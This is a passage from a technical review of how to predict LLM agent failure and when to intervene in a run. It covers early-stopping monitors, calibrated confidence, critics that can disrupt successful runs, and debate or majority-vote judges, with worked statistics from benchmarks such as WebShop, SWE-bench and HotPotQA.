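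Verifying such a target takes many successful runs. If the true survival rate is ρ, the probability that n successes all survive is ρⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least ρ, even a rule that stops none of the test successes needs:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln ρ

This comes to 29 successes for a target of 90%, 59 for 95% and 299 for 99%. An operator whose agent succeeds 20% of the time would need about 1,500 runs to verify the 99% target.

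The probe itself takes little compute, but it needs the agent's activations, which companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide. Ruan and colleagues also tried signals that don't need activations, including token probabilities and error messages. For Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, these saved only 10% of tokens at the 95% target, compared with 42% for the probes. They measured savings in tokens, not in time or money.

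### Training an agent's stated confidence

The agent can also learn from outcomes to make the forecast itself. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, October 2026), a Qwen2.5-7B agent stated with every action how confident it was that the attempt would succeed. The main reward for a confidence c was 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Like the squared error above, this reward is best on average when the agent states its true chance of success.

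Hathidara first trained on recorded runs in three text environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), TextWorld (adventure games) and WebShop.

| Predictor | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence before training | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Confidence after training | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

These AUROCs are pooled over individual steps. The last row scores well because failed runs tend to last longer, so a late step usually belongs to a failure. After Hathidara removed the effect of step number and length, the trained confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained confidence was near chance, so training added information beyond run length.

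A second experiment trained the agent on its own live runs in ALFWorld, using four versions of the reward. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of the drop came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeded. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only 6% of its steps belonged to successful runs. An agent that always stated 6% would have had a calibration error near zero, but its confidence would not have distinguished successful runs from failed ones.

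The ranking of early steps improved too, with pooled AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. However, within-task AUROC did not reliably improve, starting at 0.61 and ending between 0.59 and 0.66. The agent had learned to recognize earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. In TextWorld, within-task AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three, but the gain disappeared over the full run.

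Better forecasts of this kind can help decide which tasks to hand to a person. In ALFWorld, among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66% after training. Training did not noticeably change how often the agent succeeded overall.

Asking an untrained agent to assess its own progress can make it act worse. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), agents estimated their progress before each action in WebShop. Success fell from 57.4% to 53.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 42.8% to 36.3% for GPT-5.1. In one case, the agent treated a colour as selected when it was only available. Success rose to 59.6% and 47.3% when the prompt included examples of finished runs that the model had annotated knowing how they ended. The same examples with made-up progress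 figures gave 57.8% and 45.3%, so the real annotations added about two percentage points.

### How early a predictor can decide

The predictors above must work on tasks they have never seen. Precog-RM, which Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, introduced in October 2026, also uses earlier attempts at the same task. It converts each action and observation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small network turns the whole sequence into one point in space. Training places successful runs of a task close together and failed runs elsewhere. For a new task, Precog-RM averages the points of a few successful runs and of a few failed ones, and compares the distances d_s and d_f from the current run to those two averages:

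P(success) = e^(−d_s) / (e^(−d_s) + e^(−d_f))

A run at a distance of 1.0 from the successes and 3.2 from the failures gets a probability of 0.90.

Gill and colleagues stopped a run once this probability went above 0.9 or below 0.1:

| Benchmark | Runs stopped early | Predictions correct | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 45% | 84% | 20% |
| BFCL (function calls) | 37% | 90% | 16% |

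Lowering the threshold to 0.8 roughly doubled the savings but reduced accuracy to 74% and 77%. On a third benchmark, AgentClinic, where agents diagnose simulated patients, the predictions were close to chance at every threshold.

Task difficulty is a less likely explanation here, because Precog-RM compares each run with successes and failures of the same task. With about 33 labelled runs of each task, its within-task AUROC on complete runs was 0.78 to 0.95. That is well above the 0.50 to 0.55 that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found for early predictors, though a complete run also shows how the attempt ended.

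The method needs labelled runs of the same task, which someone buying a single kettle doesn't have. Stopping a run that is likely to succeed doesn't help the shopper either, because the order still has to be placed. Neither problem arises when a developer trains an agent by having it attempt each task many times and rewarding success. The system can then stop a run when it predicts either success or failure, and use the predicted outcome as the reward. In one such test, Gill and colleagues cut training computation by 47%. The trained agent succeeded on 31.9% of test tasks, compared with 35.0% after full training and 20.8% before training.

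### What stopping saves and what it loses

*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models to monitor agents, using the outcomes of about 4,900 coding tasks. From the fifth step on, the monitor checks the run every third step. It reads the agent's last three actions and their results, and its score is the probability of the answer token for "abort". It needs neither activations nor earlier runs of the same task. The main version averages five models with 7 billion parameters each, and one check costs about $0.0002.

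Liang and colleagues tested it on runs by GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and compared it with prompted judges that read the same text. Their measure is the cost per solved task, including the cost of monitoring. Let g be the share of the agent's running costs that stopping avoids, m the cost of monitoring as a share of those running costs, and f the share of successful runs that the monitor stops by mistake. Relative to running everything to the end, the cost per solved task is:

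(1 − g + m) / (1 − f)

Stopping therefore pays only if g is greater than m + f. The AUROCs in the table compare points in runs that had cost similar amounts so far:

| Benchmark and agent | Monitor | AUROC | Successes stopped | Failures stopped | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Luna | StopLoss | 0.62 | 1% | 5% | −4.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.63 | 8% | 20% | +116.8% |
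| SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet | StopLoss | 0.56 | 0% | 0% | +0.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet | Claude Opus 5 | 0.75 | 4% | 32% | +34.7% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Luna | StopLoss | 0.61 | 28% | 44% | −24.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Sonnet | StopLoss | 0.58 | 8% | 20% | −30.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Sonnet | Claude Opus 5 | 0.70 | 5% | 31% | −26.5% |

Claude Opus 5 was the best predictor in the study, but on SWE-bench Verified its checks added 45% to the running costs and avoided only 16% of them. On SWE-bench Pro, where runs are more expensive, its savings covered its cost. GPT-5.6 Sol's checks cost $33.20 on a set of runs that cost $28.44, while StopLoss's checks cost $0.44.

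The small monitor's 4.5% saving on the Verified runs by Luna rests on very few runs, because it stopped only 6 of 119 failures. On the Pro runs by the same agent, the monitor stopped 40 of 144 successes, although Liang and colleagues had set the threshold to stop at most 5%. The cost per solved task and the number of solved tasks both fell by a quarter, which is a bad trade for anyone who values a working fix at much more than the computation behind it. The AUROC was almost the same on both benchmarks despite this difference. Liang and colleagues suggest that successful runs on Pro are longer, which gives the monitor more chances to stop them by mistake.

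### Why a warning can do harm

Ending a run can save money, but it can't turn that run into a success. An agent that receives a warning might still change course and succeed. It might also abandon an approach that was working. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a formula for the net effect. Let p be the agent's success rate without intervention, r the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and d the share of succeeding runs that it disrupts. (Vasudev and colleagues use p for the failure rate instead.) The success rate changes by:

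(1 − p) × r − p × d

Suppose an intervention rescues a fraction r = 0.2 of failing runs and disrupts a fraction d = 0.1 of succeeding ones. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, the success rate changes by 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.04. For one that succeeds 20% of the time, it changes by 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.1 = +0.14. The intervention hurts the better agent because that agent has more successes to lose and fewer failures to rescue. The two effects cancel when the agent's original success rate p equals r / (r + d), which here is about 0.67.

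Both r and d depend on the effect of the warnings as well as the accuracy of the predictor. The rescue rate r is the share of failing runs that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of flagged failures that the warning fixes. d is the share of succeeding runs that it flags, multiplied by the share of those that the warning ruins. For example, a monitor might flag 90% of failures and 10% of successes. If its warnings fix 10% of the flagged failures but ruin 80% of the flagged successes, r is 0.09 and d is 0.08. An agent with a success rate of 64% would then lose about two percentage points. With the same warnings, even a perfect monitor would raise the agent's success rate by less than four points.

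Vasudev and colleagues measured these effects in February 2026. Their critic was a small model trained on the outcomes of runs from the question-answering benchmarks HotPotQA and GAIA. On held-out tasks its AUROC was 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a message asking it to reconsider. Each method used either the critic's raw probabilities or calibrated ones, which made four versions. The table shows the best of the four in each case:

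| Benchmark | Agent | Success without critic | Best result with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
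| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% |

MiniMax lost about 26 points on HotPotQA, although the critic's AUROC on that model's runs was 0.90. The critic helped only in ALFWorld, where all three agents usually failed, and only Qwen's gain of 2.8 points was statistically significant. A high failure rate wasn't enough for the critic to help, though. Qwen failed 81% of the GAIA tasks and the critic still didn't help, but the small losses there are uncertain because there were only 30 tasks.

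On the question-answering tasks, the critic did harm by interrupting runs in which the agent would have answered correctly within its first two steps. Asked which star of the sitcom "Roseanne" appears in "Scream 2", Qwen had the answer at once. The critic intervened, so Qwen began to search, which triggered another intervention, and Qwen ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax was especially prone to this, and the share of its HotPotQA runs that ended with no answer rose from 3% to 46%. More detailed warnings didn't reliably help. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation for each warning, Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached without a critic. MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

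Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the agent's response to correction matters more than the critic's accuracy. Their data support this only in part, because the critic's AUROC of 0.94 was measured on steps from only 21 held-out tasks and may largely reflect differences in difficulty between tasks. Deciding when to intervene requires distinguishing good and bad runs of the same task, and the critic had little ability to do that. Qwen succeeded on 51% of HotPotQA questions when the critic determined the timing of interventions and 49% when the system intervened equally often at random.

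Better evidence comes from the paper's calculation for a perfect predictor, which would intervene only in runs that were going to fail. Success on HotPotQA would rise by 4 to 8 points, depending on the agent. Making two complete attempts and always picking the better one would add 7 to 11 points. The second figure also assumes perfect judgement, but a wrong choice between two finished attempts can't cause either of them to fail.

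### Testing an intervention on fifty tasks

Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring r and d in a small trial before using a critic. The operator runs about 50 tasks with and without the critic, counts the runs it rescued and the runs it disrupted, and adopts it only if the agent's success rate is clearly below r / (r + d).

In the paper's own trial, Qwen attempted 50 ALFWorld tasks and succeeded in 10.7% of runs without the critic. The critic turned about 12% of failures into successes and about 56% of successes into failures, so the break-even success rate was 0.12 / 0.68, or about 18%. Qwen's success rate was below this threshold, so the test predicted that the critic would help. On the full set of 202 tasks, success rose from 5.8% to 7.9% when the system undid actions and to 8.6% when it added warnings.

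A trial of fifty tasks can reliably detect a collapse like MiniMax's, but not a gain or loss of a few points. The reported rates fit 150 runs, three per task, 16 of which succeeded without the critic. The critic disrupted nine of those successes and rescued 16 of the 134 failures, a net gain of seven runs. If it made no difference on average, a result at least this favourable would still occur about 11% of the time. The results are also limited to the agent, tasks and intervention in the trial, and Vasudev and colleagues warn against applying them to other kinds of task.

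Some of the rescues and disruptions happen by chance, because an agent that attempts a task twice may succeed once and fail once. The figures for picking the better of two attempts imply that an ordinary second attempt by Qwen would solve about 11 in 100 HotPotQA questions that the first had failed. The critic rescued only 7 in one set of 100 runs. Running the agent twice without the critic, as well as once with it, would show how many of the changes are due to chance.

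Changing the intervention can change r and d even with the same predictor. The critic's messages contained only a warning that something might be wrong. Canale and Soulis's judge gave a replacement action, and in web tests Andrade and colleagues' judge objected only when the agent tried to stop. Both interventions raised success.

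## Debate between two models as a value function

Debate is meant to improve a judge's scores without training. The judge reads one argument that the run is going well and another that it is going badly, then scores the run. Yu and colleagues introduced a debate-based value function for web agents in October 2024 and compared it with a single judge inside the same search. That comparison is still the main evidence, because few later systems score unfinished runs through debate.

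### Two arguments and a verdict

Each score takes three calls to a language model, and GPT-4o plays all three parts:

1. The first call receives the task, the agent's actions so far, and screenshots of the starting page and the latest page. It must give the most convincing evidence that the agent is not on the right track, in at most 100 words.
2. The second call receives the same material and argues that the agent is on the right track.
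3. The third call receives the same material and both arguments, with a warning that either may be wrong. It explains its reasoning and picks one of five verdicts, labelled A to E, which the system converts to a number between 0 and 1.

The two advocates don't see each other's arguments, so neither can answer the other. They also don't give scores. The value comes entirely from the third call:

score = judge(task, partial run, argument for, argument against)

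Yu and colleagues give an example from a classified ads site. The user wants the cheapest red Toyota priced between $3,000 and $6,000, and the agent must open its page and return the link. So far, the agent has only typed "red Toyota" into the search box, which produced a page of results.

The opposing argument is that the agent hasn't completed the task, and that some of the cars on the page have the wrong colour or price. The supporting argument is that the agent has reached the search results, which include a 2007 Yaris at $3,000 and a 2007 Corolla at $6,500. The judge notes that the agent has reached the results but hasn't identified the cheapest car, and chooses verdict C, which means the agent needs a few more actions.

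The verdict is correct, but it would fit almost any unfinished run. The opposing argument, that the task isn't complete yet, has a similar weakness because it is true of every unfinished run. The supporting argument cites a Corolla that costs more than the user will pay, and the judge's printed reasoning doesn't mention this.

The value of this state depends largely on whether the Yaris is red. At $3,000 it has the lowest price the user allows, so if it is red, no other allowed car can be cheaper. The agent could then finish in two of its four remaining actions, by opening the listing and returning the link. If the Yaris is another colour, the agent has to find the cheapest red car among the other results, which is harder. The debate drew attention to the right car, but the printed arguments don't establish its colour.

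### What the arguments could add

Yu and colleagues expected debate to have two benefits. The first was that the judge would overlook less. Suppose the kettle agent opens a page that shows the right capacity and price but gives a late delivery date in small print. A single judge may check only the capacity and price and approve the page. A model call prompted to find faults should be more likely to catch the delivery date.

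The second expected benefit was that having one side argue against the other would improve reasoning. In this system, though, an advocate gets no reward for winning, and its only incentive is the instruction in the prompt.

All three calls also use the same model and the same screenshots. If the delivery date appears only at checkout, neither advocate can mention it. If GPT-4o misreads a picture in one call, it may misread it in all three. This is a serious limitation for web agents. Yu and colleagues inspected 80 of their system's runs and found that most of the errors came from GPT-4o's poor understanding of screenshots and product images. For example, the model picked the wrong item in a grid, or assumed that the cheapest product on one page was the cheapest on the whole site.

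In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had one model play three roles in checking whether evidence supported a claim. The roles' errors were strongly correlated, especially those of the advocate and the domain expert. Ji concludes that such a panel can change how readily it approves claims without gaining independent evidence. A uniform shift in strictness wouldn't help a tree search, because it doesn't change the ranking of sibling nodes.

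### Debate and a single judge in the same search

Yu and colleagues tested both value functions in a version of Monte Carlo tree search that also stored lessons from earlier tasks. The agent, GPT-4o, could take up to five actions per task. The first three sites belong to VisualWebArena and the fourth to WebArena. Token use is given as a multiple of what the agent used without search.

| Site | Success, single judge | Success, debate | Tokens, single judge | Tokens, debate |
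|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifieds | 40.2% | 41.0% | 7.3× | 7.4× |
| Reddit | 25.2% | 28.7% | 7.3× | 9.7× |
| Shopping | 31.9% | 32.3% | 7.6× | 10.1× |
| GitLab | 20.9% | 23.5% | 6.0× | 8.8× |

Debate did better on all four sites, but the gains are small compared with the sampling error. Classifieds has 234 tasks, so each success rate there has a standard error of about 3 points. The gain on that site was 0.8 points, or two tasks. Yu and colleagues report an average gain of 1.6 points, weighting the three VisualWebArena sites equally. Across all 910 tasks, success rose from 32.53% to 33.74%, a gain of 1.2 points, or 11 tasks, about seven of which came from Reddit.

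Both versions attempted the same tasks, which makes the comparison more precise than one between two separate samples. If debate turned b failures into successes and c successes into failures, the net gain is b − c, and its standard error is approximately:

√(b + c)

A net gain of 11 tasks would reach the usual 95% threshold for statistical significance only if at most 31 of the 910 tasks changed outcome, which would be surprisingly few for an agent that samples its actions at random. If one task in ten changed, with 51 gains and 40 losses, the standard error would be 9.5 tasks, and a difference of 11 or more in either direction would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

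The results by difficulty seem to show a clearer pattern. VisualWebArena calls a task easy if a person would need one to three steps, medium for four to nine, and hard for ten or more. The percentages imply the approximate group sizes below:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Single judge | Debate | Change in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 | 50.7% | 49.3% | −3 |
| Medium | 390 | 33.6% | 34.1% | +2 |
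| Hard | 320 | 19.9% | 23.6% | +12 |

Yu and colleagues suggest that debate helps in long tasks by encouraging a more critical view of the current state, but leads to "over-thinking" about problems that don't exist in easy ones. The loss of three easy tasks is far too small to support the second claim. The gain on hard tasks is more interesting, but it is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 3 points, if the two versions are treated as separate samples. The labels are also an imperfect guide to the length of these runs. Every run ended after five actions, so the agent could solve a "hard" task only if it could finish within that limit, much faster than the label implies.

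Other parts of the system mattered more than debate. Plain Monte Carlo tree search with a single judge solved 30.22% of the tasks, and adding the stored lessons raised this to 32.53%. Starting from the full system with debate, removing the lessons about choosing actions lowered the success rate by 3.5 points, and removing search lowered it by nearly 12. Among 80 tasks that Yu and colleagues inspected, their full system beat the best-first search of Koh and colleagues on ten. They attribute six of these wins to better actions learned from past mistakes and three to the way the search balanced new and familiar options, which leaves one for all other causes, including debate.

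Their leaderboard could give a more favourable impression of the debate system, since it lists that system at 33.74% and Koh and colleagues' agent at 26.40%. Before running their tests, Yu and colleagues clarified the instructions for 127 tasks to tell the agent to open an item's page and return the link. In a sample of 75 Classifieds tasks, the clearer wording alone raised the success rate of Koh and colleagues' method from about 27% to 39%. When Yu and colleagues ran that method on all 910 tasks with the new instructions, it solved about 29%.

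### The controls the comparison lacks

Besides the arguments, the two value functions differ in how many distinct scores they can produce. The single judge's score is an average of 20 replies, while the debate ends in one verdict. If the five options correspond to evenly spaced numbers, the average can take 81 values and the debate's score only five. If all of the Toyota agent's next pages receive a C, their scores are equal, and the search falls back on how often the agent proposed each action.

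One verdict is also noisier than an average, and Koh and colleagues' search did much worse with one reply per state than with 20. A single debate verdict that matches the average of 20 replies may therefore be benefiting from the arguments. But Monte Carlo tree search already averages the scores of many states beneath an action, so it may need fewer replies per state. Testing a single judge with one reply per state in the same search would help distinguish these explanations, but Yu and colleagues did not do this. They also did not test whether averaging several debates improved the scores.

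They also had no control that used the same number of calls without debate, such as a search that uses the average verdict of three independent judges. That control might not beat a single judge by much either. In *SLMJury* (2026), where small models judged finished answers, the best majority vote of three judges was only 0.06 points more accurate than the best single judge. Another useful control would keep the opposing argument and drop the supporting one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that, for code and logic problems, one independent critique gives most of the benefit of a debate.

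Debate also used about a third more tokens on Reddit and Shopping and nearly half more on GitLab. This is probably because each of its three calls has to process the screenshots again, while the single judge's 20 replies can share one reading. The extra tokens would have allowed a larger search with the single judge. In a separate test on Classifieds, Yu and colleagues found that success kept rising as they let the debate system examine more states, up to 15 per search.

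Changing the judge also changed what the agent learned. After each task, the system looked for states where the judge's score differed most from the search's later estimate:

error = |score of the state − average score the search found beneath the action leading to it|

If the judge gave a kettle page 0.8 and the pages beneath it brought the average down to 0.3, the error would be 0.5. GPT-4o would then write a short lesson about the mistake, and the system would add the lesson to the judge's prompt in similar situations. A similar calculation picked out the agent's worst actions. A different judge therefore leads to different lessons, so debate could raise success through the lessons even if its scores ranked siblings no better.

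Yu and colleagues compared how many tasks each system completed, not how accurate the scores were. They didn't restart the agent from the scored states to measure its chance of success, and they didn't report AUROC or calibration. The gain in completed tasks is therefore only weak evidence that debate made the scores more accurate.

The scores also served as training data. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 35 recorded searches to teach it to write a value for each page and turn back when the value was low, without a debate or a search program. In a text-only test on Classifieds, the fine-tuned model succeeded on 27.8% of tasks, compared with 22.2% before training and 32.1% for the full system with search and debate. It used less than half as many tokens as the full system. However, it solved 80% of the tasks it had trained on and only 18.6% of the others, so the overall figure is weak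 evidence of how well it learned to judge new pages.

### A debate over finished patches

*SWE-Search* (2024), which appeared in the same month, uses debate at a different point, after the tree search. Its agents repair software, and a single judge called the value agent guides the search by scoring each state from −100 to 100 and explaining the score. Once the search has produced up to five finished patches, five model instances debate for three rounds about which patch to submit.

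The debate picked the right patch 84% of the time, compared with 73% for choosing the patch whose run had the highest average score. GPT-4o-mini was the exception among the models tested. The 11-point gain is much larger than any in Yu and colleagues' experiment, but it can't be credited to debate alone. The average score comes from judging one state at a time, often before a patch existed, while the five debaters see the finished patches side by side and produce 15 replies over three rounds. The printed prompts also don't assign sides, so the process is closer to a discussion among reviewers than to a contest between advocates.

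A judge can compare candidates without any debate. In one prompt from *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025), a single judge sees several partial runs from a search tree, including their observations and errors, and picks the one making the best progress. Tang and colleagues' joint judge and Hao Yu's landing experiments, described earlier, suggest that such comparison improves rankings by itself. To isolate the effect of debate, *SWE-Search* would have needed a control in which the same five models saw all the patches, chose independently and voted.

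### Later uses of debates and panels

Most later work on debating judges evaluates finished text. The survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) describes ChatEval, in which a team of models discusses the quality of an answer, and DEBATE, which adds a critic to act as devil's advocate. According to the survey, ChatEval's scores correlated about 10% to 16% better with human judgements than a single model's scores did. These judges scored complete answers, so they didn't have to predict what an agent would do next.

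In software repair, *SWE-Debate* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) holds the debate before the search. It follows the links between functions and classes to propose several chains of code through which a fault might have spread. Model instances with different roles rank the chains and choose one by vote. Each instance then proposes a repair plan and revises it after reading the others' plans. Another model combines the revised plans into one, and Monte Carlo tree search starts from there.

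One of their examples is a Django bug that stopped users from replacing an automatically generated display method with their own. An agent working alone went straight to the display method's code. In the debate, a second agent argued that the bug was in the code that registers a field, which was overwriting the user's method. The correct fix was to add a short check there for an existing method.

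Debate makes sense at the diagnosis stage because the failed software runs that Shen and colleagues studied often went wrong early, through a mistaken diagnosis. Debate at that stage could prevent the failure, whereas a judge that scores later states can only detect it. Li and colleagues report that their system resolved 6.7% more issues than the baseline and located faults 5.1% more accurately. But when they removed parts of the system one at a time, performance fell most without the step that generates several fault chains. Having several diagnoses to consider may therefore have helped more than debating them.

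Other systems use several models in the search itself. Wei and colleagues list three, MASTER, HALO and MoSA, that use Monte Carlo tree search to recruit agents, divide up tasks and manage communication. *Task-Aware LLM Council with Adaptive Decision Pathways for Decision Support* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a panel that scores partial runs. Its council contains several language models, but only one, drawn at random, scores each state. The system combines that score with a record of how often similar partial runs led to success.

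Drawing judges at random provides variety with only one call per state, but it can distort the ranking of siblings. Suppose two pages are equally good, and one council member usually scores such a page at 0.7 and another at 0.5. The page that happens to get the lenient judge will rank first. If every member scored both pages, as in an ordinary panel, the difference in leniency would cancel out.

The rule for combining the two scores can make this worse. The weight on the judge's score is:

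α = σ_judge / (σ_judge + σ_record)

Here each σ is the standard deviation of that score among the siblings. Zhu and colleagues reason that the more a score varies between siblings, the better it tells them apart. However, random error also makes scores vary. If the judges' scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, all of it noise, and the record's scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 that reflects real differences, the judges' scores still receive 80% of the weight. The council had higher success rates than its baselines on WebShop, programming problems and the Game of 24. Those results also depend on how the system chooses which model acts, so they don't show how well the panel scores states.

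*VeriCUA* (October 2026) verifies the work of agents that operate a computer. Like debate, it looks for evidence on both sides, but it uses checks instead of advocates. It examines a recorded run through several separate lines of inquiry, looking for both support and refutations in each, and confirms a requirement only if every completed line produced specific evidence for it, such as a screenshot taken after the relevant action. If the machine is still running, *VeriCUA* can also read its files and application data. For the kettle order, it could open the shop's order record and read the delivery date, which two advocates looking at the same screenshot can't do.

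## Debate compared with voting and with a single judge

The advocates in EXACT argue fixed sides and never respond to each other. In the most common form of multi-agent debate, the models all have the same role. Each one answers the question alone, reads the others' answers and reasons, and then revises its answer, usually for two to five rounds. The result is the majority vote on the last round's answers. Because the models could have voted without debating, a fair test compares the final vote with a vote on their first answers, as well as with a single model.

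### What a vote can add

Suppose three judges each give the correct verdict on a run 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two are right in 44.1%, so the majority is right in 78.4%:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The gain depends on each judge being right more than half of the time:

| Accuracy of each judge | One judge | Majority of three | Majority of five |
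|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70.0% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 40% | 40.0% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

The last row matters for agents because GPT-4.1 Mini recognized only 40% of failed runs in Andrade and colleagues' tests. A majority vote among three independent judges, each with that rate, would recognize only 35%.

The gain also depends on the errors being independent. If the three judges share every error, they always give the same verdict, and the majority is right 70% of the time, like each of them alone. For cases in between, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, give the number of independent voters that N correlated voters are worth:

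N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two judges' answers. When ρ is 0.5, five judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 2.0.

Real judges can be close to the worst case. *SLMJury* gave small models the reference answer and had them decide whether solutions to mathematics, science and general questions were correct. The best panel of three had judges with accuracies of 89.6%, 89.5% and 88.8%. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 97% of the time, but it was right 89.61% of the time. Its lead of 0.06 points over the best single judge is smaller than the standard error of 0.12 points. The other nine panels drawn from the five best judges scored between 88.82% and 89.61%, so all five must have made mostly the same mistakes.

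### Why debate can leave the average judge no better

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models debate among such judges. Each agent holds a weight for every possible answer, and the probability that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. (Formally, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those weights, then draws its answer from them, which gives the same probability.) After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

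Suppose five judges must decide whether a finished run bought the right kettle. Each starts with a weight of 7 on the correct verdict and 3 on the wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.7. In the first round, an average of 3.5 judges give the correct verdict and 1.5 give the wrong one. The expected share of the correct verdict after the update is:

(7 + 3.5) / (10 + 5) = 0.7

In general, if an agent has a total weight of S and reads n answers that are each right with probability p, its expected belief in the right answer becomes:

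(S × p + n × p) / (S + n) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a series of fair bets. Individual debates do change the judges' beliefs, but the changes cancel out on average, however many rounds the debate lasts. If all five judges happen to start with the correct verdict, each one's belief in it rises to 0.80, and if only one does, it falls to 0.53. Choi and colleagues conclude that the vote accounts for essentially all of the benefit.

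Under the same model, debate can make the vote worse. Before the debate, the majority of the five kettle judges is right 83.7% of the time. After one round, this falls to 82.6%, because all five have read the same answers and are more likely to be wrong together. If the judges' initial beliefs are weaker, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 7 and 3, the majority's accuracy falls to 78.0%. In both cases, the average judge is still right 70% of the time.

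The theorem requires the average belief of the agents a judge reads to equal the judge's own belief. This holds when all agents start with the same beliefs and everyone reads everyone. In the model, each answer also counts as one vote, whatever the reasons given for it. A judge that points to the delivery date on the order page has no more influence than one that misread the price. The result depends mostly on this assumption, since a debate in which reasons have no effect could hardly favour the truth. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the result applies to real language models.

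### How the model fits the data

Choi and colleagues had five copies of a small model debate questions from seven benchmarks, mostly in arithmetic, general knowledge and common sense. They tried three patterns of communication, with two, three or five rounds each. The table shows average accuracy, with the best of the nine debate settings for each model:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
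| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best debate setting | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

For Qwen, the vote's whole lead comes from the arithmetic benchmark, where the vote was right 99% of the time and the debates 43% to 84%. Without that benchmark, the best debate setting averages 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. For Llama, the vote still leads by 2.3 points without arithmetic.

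To test the martingale directly, Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of the five agents from round to round and found that it barely changed. This fits the theorem, but accuracy would also stay flat if the agents rarely changed their answers. The arithmetic results fit less well. When every Qwen agent read all the others, accuracy was 67% after three rounds, below the 81% of a single answer. If the agents copied each other without favouring right or wrong answers, a group that starts at 99% shouldn't fall below the accuracy of a single member, so some of these debates must have favoured wrong answers.

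Choi and colleagues also tried to steer debate towards correct answers. In one version, an agent kept its answer whenever it matched the previous round's majority. In another, it adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both raised Qwen's average over ordinary debate, but no setting exceeded 76.3%, which was still below the plain vote. When each agent had a different role, such as doctor or programmer, the best debate scored 84.2% on medical questions, compared with 82.4% for the vote.

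### Letting reasons count

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reach the opposite conclusion from different assumptions. In their model, each judge works from an interpretation of the task. One judge of the kettle run may take the question to be whether the order meets every requirement, and another whether the agent ordered a kettle. After reading the other responses, a judge updates its belief in each interpretation θ by Bayes' rule:

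P(θ | task, responses) ∝ P(θ) × P(task | θ) × Π P(response_j | θ)

The final product includes every response, so a response that would be very unlikely under a wrong interpretation counts heavily against that interpretation. In the model of Choi and colleagues, the same response would count as one vote. The judge also weighs the task again in each round.

Hu and colleagues state a theorem that debate beats the initial vote under five conditions:

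- The correct interpretation makes correct verdicts more likely than any other interpretation does.
- The task fits the correct interpretation better than it fits any other.
- No judge rules out any interpretation at the start.
- The responses are independent once the interpretation is fixed.
- At least one first response fits the correct interpretation better than any other.

These conditions seem too weak for the conclusion because they allow wrong responses to be more convincing than correct ones. Suppose four of seven judges give the correct verdict with vague reasons, and the other three give the wrong verdict with detailed and plausible reasons. The majority vote is correct, but all seven judges can end up with the wrong verdict after updating by Bayes' rule. Debate helps in this model only if correct responses also tend to be stronger evidence than wrong ones.

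Liu and colleagues keep the counting model of Choi and colleagues but add a private critique, in which each agent examines what it has read and shifts some weight on its own account. The expected belief in the right answer then changes as follows:

E[p_t] = p_{t−1} + δ / (S + C)

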